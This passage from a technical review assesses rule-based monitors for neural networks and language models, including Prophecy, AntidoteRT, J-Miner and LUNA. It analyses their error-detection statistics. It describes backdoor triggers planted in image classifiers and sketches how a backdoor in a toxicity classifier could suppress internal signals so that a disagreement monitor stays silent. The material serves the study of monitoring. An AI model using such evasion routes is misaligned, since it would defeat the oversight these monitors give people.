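Prophecy's monitor command predicts whether the network's answer is right. The engineer labels the training inputs as correctly or incorrectly classified and builds a separate tree for each of several layers. A new input follows one path through each tree, so it normally matches one rule per layer. The monitor returns "correct" or "incorrect", whichever more of these rules predict, or "uncertain" if there is a tie.

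An "incorrect" verdict is a known-fault alarm, because the rules behind it come from earlier mistakes. The monitor has no real equivalent of a coverage alarm, because a decision tree assigns every input to some leaf, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. Two trees can easily agree on "correct" for such an input even though the training data gives neither a basis for that verdict.

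*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) compared Prophecy with two other error detectors, DeepInfer and SelfChecker. Two of Prophecy's developers worked on the study. DeepInfer works backwards from the output to derive conditions that the input should meet, and flags inputs that violate too many of them. SelfChecker estimates, at each layer, which class's training activations are most similar to those of the new input. It raises an alarm if most of the selected layers indicate a class other than the one the network chose.

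The study used 29 small networks that make predictions from tables of data, such as bank and medical records, and one network that classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Its main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here TP is the number of errors the monitor flagged, FN the errors it missed, FP the false alarms, and TN the correct answers it did not flag. A perfect monitor scores 1 and a random one scores 0. On the tabular networks, the average scores were 0.41 for DeepInfer, 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy. The results on the image network were very different.

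| Monitor | Errors caught | False alarm rate | MCC | Errors counted (TP + FN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecy | 4.9% | 2.3% | 0.062 | 1,860 |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | 74.0% | 17.9% | 0.497 | 2,043 |
| DeepInfer, modified for images | 89.5% | 26.6% | 0.626 | 4,401 |
| SelfChecker | 63.6% | 2.6% | 0.688 | 1,955 |

Prophecy at first caught almost no errors. Pinconschi and colleagues put this down to the network's high accuracy on its training data, which left the trees few mistakes to learn from. Once they balanced correct and incorrect examples, Prophecy caught three-quarters of the errors, but it also raised 1,423 false alarms on 10,000 images, compared with 207 for SelfChecker. Prophecy took 26 seconds to check the images, while SelfChecker took more than 22 minutes. Prophecy was also the only one of the three tools that worked on both tables and images without modification.

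The error counts in the table's last column give reason to distrust the ranking. The network misclassified 1,955 of the 10,000 test images, so every row should show that number, but only SelfChecker's does. DeepInfer's count is more than twice as high. The results on tabular data have the same problem. For one bank network with 202 errors, the counts imply 232 errors for Prophecy, 538 for SelfChecker and 648 for DeepInfer. Prophecy's weak initial result on images is probably real, since its count is close to the true one, but the averages of 0.41, 0.33 and 0.31 aren't comparable because they rest on different error counts.

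Pinconschi and colleagues also point out that monitors of this type mainly suit inputs from the same distribution as the training data. The monitors are designed to predict ordinary mistakes on such inputs.

### A guard for an aircraft on a taxiway

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that helps to steer a plane along a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, 2023) used Prophecy rules to reject images on which these estimates were likely to be poor. They counted an estimate as invalid if it was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. They extracted rules for invalid estimates from 5,554 images with known positions, using 160 neurons across three layers, and kept the rules that matched many images. One extracted rule had eight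 conditions and matched 755 images, all with invalid estimates.

Păsăreanu and colleagues then tried the selected rules on 11,108 images. The rules rejected 1,983, or 18%. On the remaining images, the average error was 1.07 metres instead of 1.185, and 6.39 degrees instead of 7.86. They also sorted the estimates into five positions and three headings. The share of estimates in the right category rose from 62.39% to 65.78% for position and from 69.99% to 76% for heading.

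The guard removed 1,143 of the 3,333 images with the wrong heading category (about a third) and 840 of the 7,775 with the right one (about a ninth). Some of those 840 images may have had a poor position estimate, though.

To find out how this affects the plane, Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled the whole control loop. At each step, the model draws a position and heading estimate at random, using the error frequencies measured on the images. A simple controller steers according to the estimate, and the plane moves to a new position. The program PRISM then calculates the probability that the plane ends up more than 8 metres from the centre line or turned by more than 35 degrees. With the guard, the system takes another picture whenever a rule matches, and aborts after ten rejected pictures in a row. The guard lowered the probability of both kinds of failure, with an estimated probability of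 aborting of about one in a million.

That last figure optimistically assumes that every new picture has the same 82.1% chance of passing, regardless of what happened to the one before. In practice, a second picture taken from nearly the same spot in the same light will produce nearly the same activations, which will probably match the same rule again. Rejections would then come in long runs and the system would abort far more often. The analysis also assumes that the mix of images never changes. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge this and call relaxing the assumption an important task for future work. Until someone does, the result supports using such rules to filter out familiar kinds of error, but doesn't show how well they would work in weather or on surfaces that the data didn't include.

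### Detecting a backdoor

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a network and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Backdoors are useful for testing monitors because the experimenters know which inputs activate the planted behaviour. On those inputs, the network reaches its output by a process it never uses on clean data, so the detection rate comes closer to measuring how well a monitor catches departures from usual reasoning than it does in experiments on ordinary errors.

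Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *AntidoteRT*, trained three networks to respond to a white square in the corner of an image. The square made a digit network output "7", a CIFAR-10 network output "horse" and a traffic-sign network output "watch for children". Usman and colleagues then ran each network on clean images and poisoned ones (those with the square), whose true labels were known, and recorded the neuron values in the last dense layer before the output. They labelled correct and incorrect answers separately, for example "7, correct" and "7, wrong", and had Prophecy build a decision tree from the recorded values and these labels.

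AntidoteRT doesn't require advance information about which images are poisoned or which class the attacker chose. A poisoned network still classifies most clean images correctly, so most of its mistakes come from the trigger, and the best-supported rule for wrong answers identifies the attacker's target class. At runtime, AntidoteRT flags any image that matches one of the rules for wrong answers in that class.

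For the digits, the learning data contained 5,000 clean images and either 1,250 or 50 poisoned ones. Usman and colleagues call these settings 25% and 1% and used the same percentages for the other two networks.

| Network | Detected (25% setting) | False alarms (25%) | Detected (1% setting) | False alarms (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 86.48% | 0.90% | 54.24% | 0.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.14% | 1.72% | 75.79% | 1.51% |
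| Traffic signs | 95.43% | 0.50% | 91.79% | 0.28% |

These are good results, especially for traffic signs. STRIP, a detector that alters an image repeatedly and checks whether the network's answer is suspiciously stable, caught 54% of the poisoned digits, 89% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images and none of the poisoned traffic signs. In a subtler attack, the trigger is a sunset-like tint that looks different in each image. AntidoteRT detected 88.26% of these images with 2.81% false alarms, while STRIP again detected none.

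The alarms would be less useful if attacks were rare. If one traffic sign in 10,000 carried the trigger, a million images would include 100 poisoned ones. With the 25% rules, AntidoteRT would catch about 95 of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms. AntidoteRT responds to an alarm by blanking out the part of the image that seems to contain the trigger and running the network again, which takes little enough computation to make the false alarms tolerable. After this step, the network labeled 93.54% of the poisoned traffic signs correctly. The step worked on only 4.6% of the images with the sunset tint, which has no single patch to blank out.

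The main limitation of AntidoteRT is that it requires an existing collection of poisoned images. Usman and colleagues acknowledge this and note that STRIP doesn't need any. Their experiments also used the same kind of trigger to learn and test the rules. The monitor keeps only rules for wrong answers in one class, so there is little reason to expect it to catch a second backdoor that leads to a different class. AntidoteRT is good evidence that a few conditions on neurons can pick out an abnormal process once examples of that process are available.

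### A rule chosen from 263,168 activations

All the networks so far are small by current standards. In 2025, Gopinath and colleagues tried Prophecy on CLIP, a much larger OpenAI network that matches images with captions. CLIP sorted 5,173 pictures into cars and trucks by choosing the better-fitting caption, with 98.12% accuracy. The researchers then looked for rules that predict its mistakes, using 400 correctly classified images and 97 misclassified ones. At the layer they chose, each image produces 257 × 1,024 = 263,168 activations. The support and recall figures imply that they used 348 of the images for training, 48 of them misclassified, and the other 149 for testing, 49 of them misclassified.

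| What the rule predicts | Conditions | Training precision | Training recall | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 3 | 100% | 43.75% | 36.36% | 8.16% |
| A correct answer | 6 | 100% | 92.33% | 66.99% | 69.00% |

The test results don't support the claim by Gopinath and colleagues that the rules "show potential in capturing the logic that impacts VLM behavior" (a VLM is a vision-language model). The rule for wrong answers matched 11 test images, of which CLIP had misclassified 4. Since a third of the test images were misclassified, 11 picked at random would typically include 3 or 4 misclassified ones. The rule for correct answers matched 69% of the correctly classified images and 69% of the misclassified ones, so it had no predictive value. In a second attempt, they built separate rules for misclassified cars and misclassified trucks. These matched 12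 test images in total, and 4 of the matches were right.

The 100% precision in training is not a finding, because Prophecy discards every leaf that isn't pure. The question is how easily a pure leaf can arise by chance. Suppose the activations were random noise, unrelated to CLIP's mistakes. For any one neuron, the probability that the five training images with the lowest activations were all misclassified would be

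$$\frac{48}{348}\cdot\frac{47}{347}\cdot\frac{46}{346}\cdot\frac{45}{345}\cdot\frac{44}{344}\approx 0.00004$$

That probability is tiny, but among 263,168 neurons it would happen about eleven times, and about eleven more times for the five highest activations. The tree-building algorithm looks for such coincidences. After the first split, it searches all the neurons again within a smaller group of images, where coincidences are even easier to find. Three splits were enough to isolate 21 misclassified images from all the others. The digit network's rules held up better on test data because their trees had at most 32 neurons to choose from and 60,000 images to learn from.

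Trees built this way are also unstable. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the guide to the library that Prophecy uses, warns that small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree. Pinconschi and colleagues found that Prophecy's results varied between runs until they fixed the random seed. The first condition of the CLIP rule is that neuron 139,445 is at most −1.788, but slightly different images might have led to a different neuron, so the choice of this one should not be treated as meaningful.

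Google's *Overfitting and pruning*, a page from a course on decision trees, recommends limiting a tree's depth or requiring a minimum number of examples in each leaf. The second measure would rule out the smallest chance groupings. Limiting depth would have done little here, since the rule for wrong answers had only three conditions. Neither measure supplies more examples of the fault. With an accuracy of 98.12% on 5,173 images, CLIP made about 97 mistakes, and Gopinath and colleagues had already used practically all of them. A more reliable network would provide even fewer mistakes for learning a known-fault rule. The remaining option is to reduce the number of quantities the tree can choose from, for instance by replacing raw activations with a smaller set of meaningful features.

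## Compact rules recovered from language-model classifiers

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from classifiers built from language models. It translates a classifier's activations into words, keeps the 16 or so that best separate the classifier's predictions, and fits a rule that imitates the classifier. It selects from a few thousand words at most. Prophecy's rules for CLIP failed on test images largely because the tree could choose from 263,168 unnamed activations.

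### Reading activations as words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer produces a list of activations called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix to score every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Hidden states in earlier layers are harder to interpret because later layers still transform them.

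Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, deal with this by averaging out what the remaining layers do. If someone slightly changes the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer ℓ and token t, the final hidden states at that token and all later ones change too. A Jacobian matrix records how strongly each number at the end responds to each number at the start. Their method, the Jacobian lens, takes the average of this matrix over a thousand texts:

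$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

To read a hidden state, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and applies the model's ordinary output step. The top-scoring words are those the hidden state would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average over many contexts. When Gurnee and colleagues told Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

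The lens misses a lot that a monitor might need. It covers only concepts with single-token names, its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and it cannot read most of the features that a model represents.

### From words to a rule

Gao and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model, for each of six yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a text message is spam or whether a headline is sarcastic. J-Miner applies the lens to every token of the message in each of the classifier's last ten layers and keeps the top three words for each token at each layer. It removes words that belong to the prompt or would give away the label, such as "spam", and merges the rest into one set per message. A word counts as present if it is in that set, whether or not it occurs in the message.

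J-Miner then ranks every word that is present in at least 3% of the messages by

$$\Delta(v)=|\pi_1(v)-\pi_0(v)|$$

Here $\pi_1(v)$ is the share of messages with verdict 1 in which the word v is present, and $\pi_0(v)$ is the same share for verdict 0. Suppose "cash" were present in 80% of the messages that the classifier labels spam and in 5% of the rest. Then Δ would be 0.75, and the rule "spam if 'cash' is present" would match 80% of the spam verdicts and 95% of the others, an average of 87.5%. J-Miner keeps the K words with the largest Δ.

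The last step fits a rule to the classifier's own verdicts on 1,194 text messages, or on 2,400 examples for each of the other tasks. The rule can be a Boolean formula with at most five conditions, or a linear scorecard:

$$z=b+\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j c_j$$

In the scorecard, $c_j$ is 1 if word j is present and 0 if it isn't, $w_j$ is the word's weight, and b is a constant. The verdict is 1 if z is above zero. For the input "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the lens detects "amazing" at "soooo", along with "bad" and "worse". The two negative words outweigh the positive one, so z is −2.255 and the scorecard returns "negative", as the classifier does.

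Gao and colleagues define decision distortion as the probability that the rule's verdict differs from the classifier's:

$$\varepsilon=\Pr[\,g(c(X))\neq f(X)\,]$$

where f(X) is the classifier's verdict on a random input X and g(c(X)) is the rule's. Distortion is therefore 1 minus fidelity. The minimum variable budget, $K^{\star}_{\delta}$, is the smallest number of words with which some rule keeps distortion at or below a chosen limit δ. Computing it is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, but Gao and colleagues could check all one-word and two-word scorecards exhaustively. With a limit of 10%, the budget is one word for spam, two for toxicity and three for formality. The other three tasks need at least three.

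These budgets apply to the examples used to build the rules. The best two-word rule for toxicity had a fidelity of 90.5% on those examples and 86.3% on new ones.

### How closely the rules match

The table gives the fidelity of the scorecards on test sets of 300 text messages and 600 inputs for each of the other tasks. The scorecard in the last column used 16 words that occur in the text itself.

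| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Fidelity, 1 word | Fidelity, 16 words | Fidelity, 64 words | Fidelity, 16 words from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 98.0% | 95.0% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment | 90.5% | 69.8% | 84.3% | 87.3% | 62.3% |
| Formality | 94.8% | 83.3% | 95.3% | 96.5% | 78.7% |
| Film reviews | 94.5% | 76.0% | 89.5% | 91.8% | 69.8% |
| Toxicity | 85.5% | 77.8% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 61.0% |
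| Sarcasm | 88.8% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 82.8% | 66.3% |
| Average | 92.0% | 76.7% | 88.8% | 91.3% | 71.7% |

With 16 words, the rules match an average of 88.8% of the classifiers' verdicts, which is good for rules this short. The words also held up much better on new data than the CLIP rules did, as all 96 words selected across the six tasks still pointed towards the same verdict in the test sets. The rules work less well for sarcasm, where the one-word rule barely beats always giving the classifier's most common verdict (54.8%), and even the 64-word rule misses more than a sixth of the verdicts.

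The scorecards pick up information that isn't explicit in the text. When a selected word was present in the hidden states, it appeared in the message only 9.8% of the time on average. This is encouraging for monitoring, because a rule that depended only on the text couldn't detect a change in how the classifier processes that text.

Gao and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with other models of up to about 4 billion parameters, and fidelity ranged from 77.3% to 94.2%. Fidelity didn't improve with size; the 4-billion-parameter Qwen averaged 87.7% on the four tasks, against 89.9% for the smallest Qwen.

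### Disagreement as an alarm

Gao and colleagues offer the rules as explanations and as a way to audit classifiers for spurious cues before deployment. They don't propose using the rules as a monitor, so everything below about alarms is extrapolated from their results. The obvious design is to run the scorecard alongside the classifier and raise an alarm when the two disagree.

With an average fidelity of 88.8%, that alarm would go off on about 11.2% of normal inputs. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 inputs are departures and the monitor catches every one of them. The other 9,990 inputs would produce about 1,119 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real would be

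$$\frac{10}{10+0.112\times 9{,}990}\approx 0.9\%$$

Someone would have to check about 113 alarms to find one departure. The rule could disagree with the classifier on only 0.1% of normal inputs if half of the alarms were to be real. The most faithful rule in the table, the 64-word one for spam, disagreed on 1.3%, which would still mean about 133 false alarms for every 10 real ones. An engineer could ignore disagreements where z is close to zero, but would then also miss some departures.

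Assuming that the monitor catches all ten is optimistic. No one has tested these rules on inputs known to be departures, and the closest evidence concerns errors. The six classifiers got 281 test inputs wrong. The 16-word scorecards produced the same wrong answer on 186 of them (66.2%), so the monitor would have raised an alarm on the other 95. The number of alarms on correct answers follows from the fidelity figures and the sizes of the test sets.

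| Task | Alarms on errors | Alarms on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 3 of 6 (50%) | 2 of 294 (0.7%) |
| Sentiment | 18 of 57 (32%) | 76 of 543 (14%) |
| Formality | 7 of 31 (23%) | 21 of 569 (3.7%) |
| Film reviews | 12 of 33 (36%) | 51 of 567 (9.0%) |
| Toxicity | 25 of 87 (29%) | 32 of 513 (6.2%) |
| Sarcasm | 30 of 67 (45%) | 120 of 533 (23%) |
| All | 95 of 281 (34%) | 302 of 3,019 (10%) |

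Disagreement was more common on errors in every task, so it carries some information. About 24% of the alarms would have fallen on errors, compared with 8.5% of inputs picked at random. But the monitor would have missed two thirds of the errors. If it did equally badly on departures, it would catch three or four of the ten in the earlier example, and only 0.3% of its alarms would mark actual departures.

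Departures from usual reasoning might be easier or harder to catch than errors. When the scorecard reproduces a mistake, the classifier may have followed its usual cues to the wrong label, in which case a monitor for unusual reasoning should not flag it. One of Gao and colleagues' controls is consistent with this. They kept the same 16 words but fitted the weights to the true labels, and the new scorecards still repeated 179 of the 281 mistakes. So for most of the mistakes, the words in the hidden states favored the wrong label even when the weights were not fitted to the classifier's outputs.

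Whether the monitor catches a departure would also depend on where in the network it happens. Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor in the toxicity classifier, so that any comment with a secret phrase passes as non-toxic. The trigger might leave "hate" and similar words in the hidden states and override them only when the classifier picks its label. The scorecard would then return "toxic", and the monitor would raise an alarm because the two disagree. But the trigger might instead prevent those words from forming in the hidden states. With none of its words present, the scorecard would return its default verdict, which for this task is "non-toxic". That matches the classifier's label, so the monitor would raise no alarm. Like Prophecy's trees, a scorecard has a verdict for every input, so it can't raise a coverage alarm either.

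### Agreement without a shared mechanism

A rule can match a classifier's verdicts without matching its process. Gao and colleagues' last experiment shows this, although they ran it for another purpose. They trained a small text reader, with 33 million parameters, to predict from the text alone which of the 16 words the lens would find, then fed its predictions into the unchanged scorecard. The reader got all 16 words right on only 18.4% of inputs and got an average of 3.7 words wrong per input, yet fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. They trained a second reader to match the classifier's verdicts as well as the words. It got an average of 4.2 words wrong, and fidelity rose to 93.3%.

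The version that agreed with the classifier most often was therefore the least accurate about its internal workings. Anyone choosing a monitor by fidelity would pick this version. That would lower the false alarm rate to 6.7%, but the monitor would no longer use the classifier's activations at all.

Much of the agreement between the classifier and the rule probably arises because both are usually right. The scorecards with weights fitted to the true labels had an average fidelity of 88.7%, practically the same as those fitted to the classifier's verdicts. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found something similar when they compared 11 language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured how strongly each model leaned towards one answer, then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much the leaning changed. For a typical pair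 of models, the leanings of one accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of deletions accounted for only 45%, or 17% when single words were deleted instead. The models often agreed on the answer but not on which parts of the text supported it. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose correct answer was "true", the figure for leanings fell to 50%, not far above the 43% for deletions. So a good part of the original 72% came from both models telling true from false.

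An imitation can closely match a network's outputs even when it uses features with no known counterpart in the network. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) described school essays by 61 properties, such as sentence length and punctuation problems, and used these to imitate networks that grade essays. The imitations accounted for 81% to 95% of the variation in the networks' scores on new essays. Hemenway and Wolfe warn that an imitation explains only the behaviour it can reproduce, and that the importance of a composite property like "analytical sophistication" doesn't show that the network represents it.

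*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* sets a stricter standard, under which a rule is faithful to a model only if it passes four tests:

1. The rule's predicted probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
2. Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's.
3. Its choices agree with the model's on held-out data with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)
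4. It survives an intervention that preserves only the components of the model that the rule names.

Of the four tests, the intervention matters most for a monitor, because the other three compare only outputs. The study's models predict the label of a new table row from rows that already have labels. The rule proposed for one of them, TabPFNv2, is a vote in which each labelled row counts towards its own class in proportion to its attention, a weight that the model calculates for each row, in layer 9. The rule met the standard on 40 of 49 datasets. When the researchers gave all rows equal attention in that layer, the model's accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. The model evidently depends on the component named in the rule, although later layers may contribute too.

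Another model, TabICLv2, has nearly the same accuracy but follows a different rule. It behaves as if it averaged the labelled rows of each class and chose the class with the nearest average. This rule met the standard on 43 datasets. Applying the voting rule to TabICLv2 lowered accuracy by almost 40 points. A third model, Mitra, came close to following the voting rule, with a correlation of 0.89, but failed the accuracy test by 1.5 points.

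A rule that names the right component can also predict behaviour on untested inputs. The voting rule implies that TabPFNv2 should be vulnerable to attacks that flip the labels of the rows receiving the most attention, and the researchers' attacks confirmed this kind of weakness. The study nevertheless presents its rules as descriptions that an experiment could refute, and says they "are not claims about internal computation".

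J-Miner's scorecards would pass some of these tests. With two classes of about equal size, a kappa of 0.8 corresponds to a fidelity of about 90%. The scorecards for spam, formality and toxicity reach that level and come within 3 points of their classifiers' accuracy. Those for sentiment, film reviews and sarcasm do neither.

Gao and colleagues' closest experiment to the intervention test edits the text. They took the word with the largest influence on the scorecard, deleted the parts of the message where the lens had found it, and checked whether the classifier's leaning moved in the direction the scorecard implied. In one comment, the lens found "hate" at "dark" and "shameless", and deleting those two words changed the classifier's verdict from toxic to non-toxic. Across the six tasks, the direction was right 61% of the time on average, against 48% when they deleted the same number of random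 words. This shows that the words are relevant to the classifier's decisions, but the effect is modest. Deleting text also changes many activations at once, so, as Gao and colleagues point out, the test can't isolate the causal effect of a single variable.

Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, extract rules by intervening on a language model. They give the model sums with numbers from 0 to 299, replace one of its activations with that activation's average value, and record which answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They then fit a rule that predicts these changes from properties of the sum, such as whether the first number is divisible by 3. In Qwen2-7B, they found 135 activations with a sizeable effect, and the rules for 114 of them reached a Matthews correlation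 coefficient of at least 0.70 on held-out sums. The smaller Qwen2-1.5B had 40 such activations, and the rules for only 12 of them reached 0.70.

These rules are a sounder basis for a monitor than J-Miner's, because each one describes when a specific part of the model demonstrably affects the answer. Sovrano and colleagues mention that rules that depend only on the prompt could serve as a "one-pass runtime gate". However, arithmetic is an unusually convenient case, because addition, subtraction and multiplication each have only 90,000 possible pairs of numbers, and every problem has a known answer.

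### Rules for attention features

A monitor for a general-purpose language model would need rules about the model's parts, because the model doesn't produce a single classification for rules to reproduce. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) took a first step toward such rules using GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They studied its attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. To get readable units, they used sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

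One feature of a head in the first layer becomes active at the token "then" if "If" occurred earlier. Friedman and colleagues call this a skip-gram rule and write it as [If] … [then]. They find such rules in the model's weights by calculating two scores:

$$\mathrm{attn}(q,k)=d_q^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,d_k,\qquad \mathrm{value}(k)=d_k^{\top}W_V^{\top}u$$

The vectors $d_q$ and $d_k$ represent a feature at the current token and a feature at an earlier one, $u$ represents the head's output feature, and the $W$'s are the head's weight matrices. The attention score measures how strongly feature $q$ makes the head attend to feature $k$. The value score measures how strongly $k$ then activates the output feature. If both scores are positive, the rule predicts that the output feature will be active whenever $q$ and $k$ are. With 24,576 input features there are about 604 million possible pairs for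 each output feature, so the method first narrows them down to 10,000.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most of the features well, although the fit was worse in higher layers. These rules are meant to hold for any text, unlike a graph of the model's computation on a single prompt.

Some features need other kinds of rule. One feature responds to the end of a web address, following the rule [://] … [com], but "twitter" in the text draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, and found signs of such rules for more than a quarter of the features even in the first layer. They put the distracting word in front of the text one to four times, and each extra copy weakened the feature further. They also found a few counting rules, such as one for a feature that becomes more active the more often "games" appears. A monitor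 that used only the skip-gram rules would raise a false alarm on an ordinary Twitter link, because the web-address feature would be inactive where those rules predict activity.

The reported fit probably overstates how well the rules would work for monitoring. The test measured how well they separated the texts that activated a feature most strongly from random texts that didn't activate it at all. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that such a test rarely includes texts that look as if they should activate the feature but don't, and those are the most likely to cause false alarms.

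### The distance to a chat model

GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, has 144 attention heads, and Friedman and colleagues gave each one a dictionary of 2,048 output features. At 100 rules per feature, a complete description of the heads would take about 29 million rules. That description would still leave out how heads work together, what the layers between them do, and how features combine from one layer to the next.

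J-Miner avoids this explosion by describing only one decision between a few labels. With more than two labels, its fidelity varied widely. It was 99.3% for three kinds of request to a voice assistant and 86.3% for seven, although the classifier itself was right 98.2% of the time on the seven. For three hate speech labels, fidelity was 66.0%. A chat model has no short list of labels, and two answers can mean the same thing in different words, so it isn't clear what fidelity would measure. Chlenski and colleagues limited their study to classification for a similar reason and write that open-ended text would require new scoring functions.

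Treating each token of the answer as a separate decision would make false alarms more common. Suppose a rule matched the model's choice of token 99.9% of the time, far better than any of J-Miner's results. If the mismatches were independent, about 39% of normal 500-token answers would contain at least one mismatch, because $1-0.999^{500}\approx 0.39$.

The Jacobian lens already works on large chat models such as Sonnet 4.5, but there is not yet a rule that gets from the words it finds to the answer. For now, J-Miner suits classifiers that screen messages for spam or toxicity, where a second check on one input in nine might be practical. A scorecard also records only which words were present somewhere in the message, not their order, so it can't describe reasoning with several steps.

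## State machines extracted from language models and agents

A finite-state machine is a rule set that, unlike J-Miner's scorecards, describes the order of events. It has a fixed number of states and a table of permitted transitions, and each symbol it reads moves it from its current state to the next. In a ticket barrier, for example, a valid ticket changes the state from "locked" to "open", and a person walking through changes it back. If engineers fill in the table from a system's normal behaviour, any step without an entry can raise a coverage alarm.

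A Markov chain also gives each transition a probability, which depends only on the current state. *ProbGuard* (2025), a method for predicting when an AI agent is about to do something unsafe, gives an example with 184 steps that began with the agent in the kitchen and the stove off. Of these, 31 ended with the stove on, so this transition has a probability of 31/184, or 16.85%. A monitor can use these probabilities to score a sequence by how unlikely it is, instead of just accepting or rejecting it.

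Engineers can build a state machine from a language model's visible actions or from its hidden states. The actions are easy to reduce to a few readable states, but they show only what the model did. Its hidden states, which are hard to reduce this way, might reveal how it reaches an answer.

### Machines built from hidden states

Song, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *LUNA*, built Markov chains from the hidden states of three open language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For each token, a 7-billion-parameter model produces 131,072 activations (4,096 in each of 32 layers). LUNA compresses these with principal component analysis, which keeps only their positions along the directions in which they vary most. It then divides the compressed space into abstract states, either with a regular grid or by clustering nearby points. Each token falls into one abstract state, so a text becomes a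 sequence of states. The probability of moving from one state to another is the fraction of moves out of the first state, across the training texts, that led to the second.

The next step is to score how normal the behaviour is. To detect false answers, a state's score is the average truthfulness of the training answers that passed through it. To detect unfamiliar texts, LUNA scores each transition by its probability. It averages the scores over the whole text and flags the text if the average is low.

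When a model wrongly answered that water vapour is denser than air, the answer scored 0.04 and the state at the word "denser" scored 0.01. In another example, a sentence rewritten in Shakespearean style scored 0.34, against 0.78 for an ordinary sentence. The truthfulness score gives a known-fault alarm because it requires labelled false answers. The transition score needs only normal texts, which makes it a graded version of a coverage alarm and more relevant for catching unforeseen departures.

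Song and colleagues tried 180 combinations of settings, such as the number of states and the clustering method. The table shows how many produced a statistically significant difference between normal and abnormal texts, and the AUROC of those that did.

| What the monitor had to detect | Model | Settings with a significant difference | Mean AUROC of those settings | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
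| Sentences in an unfamiliar style | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Sentences in an unfamiliar style | Llama2-7b | 50% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Text altered to mislead the model | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Text altered to mislead the model | Llama2-7b | 51% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| False answers to trick questions (TruthfulQA) | Alpaca-7b | 20% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| False answers to trick questions (TruthfulQA) | Llama2-7b | 33% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
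| Faulty programs (HumanEval) | CodeLlama-13b | 64% | 0.69 | 0.90 |

The mean values are weak, and they overstate the method's performance because they exclude the settings that failed. The best values are much better, but an engineer could find those settings only by testing all of them on labelled abnormal texts. That removes the transition score's main advantage, that it can be learned from normal texts alone. Some of the machines were also far too large for anyone to read. The setting that reached 0.83 on altered text used a grid with about 150 billion possible states for a dataset of 11,484 texts, so nearly all of its states must have been empty. Even in a small machine, a state is just a numbered cluster, and LUNA records only how the texts that passed through it turned out.

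Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics*, reported better results with a similar method called PoLLMgraph. They use 250 abstract states and estimate separate transition probabilities for true and false answers. If $o_1,\dots,o_n$ are the states of a new answer and y stands for "true" or "false", then

$$\Pr(y\mid o_{1:n})\;\propto\;\Pr(y)\,\Pr(o_1\mid y)\prod_{t=2}^{n}\Pr(o_t\mid o_{t-1},y)$$

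The monitor picks whichever label makes the observed sequence more probable. On TruthfulQA, this version had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73, depending on the language model and how the states were formed. A second version uses a hidden Markov model, which assumes that 100 unobserved states produce the observed ones. Its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.88 on TruthfulQA and 0.71 to 0.75 on HaluEval, another set of questions. No competing method exceeded 0.67 on either set.

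Zhu and colleagues credit the transitions between states for these results, but their own formula gives reason for doubt. To make the hidden Markov version easier to compute, they assume at prediction time that each unobserved state s depends only on the label and not on the state before it. The formula then reduces to

$$\Pr(y\mid o_{1:n})\;\propto\;\Pr(y)\prod_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{s}\Pr(s\mid y)\,\Pr(o_t\mid s)$$

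This product is the same whatever order the observed states occur in, so the more successful version uses their order while learning but ignores it when evaluating an answer. It mostly detects which states occurred, much as J-Miner's scorecards detect which words were present.

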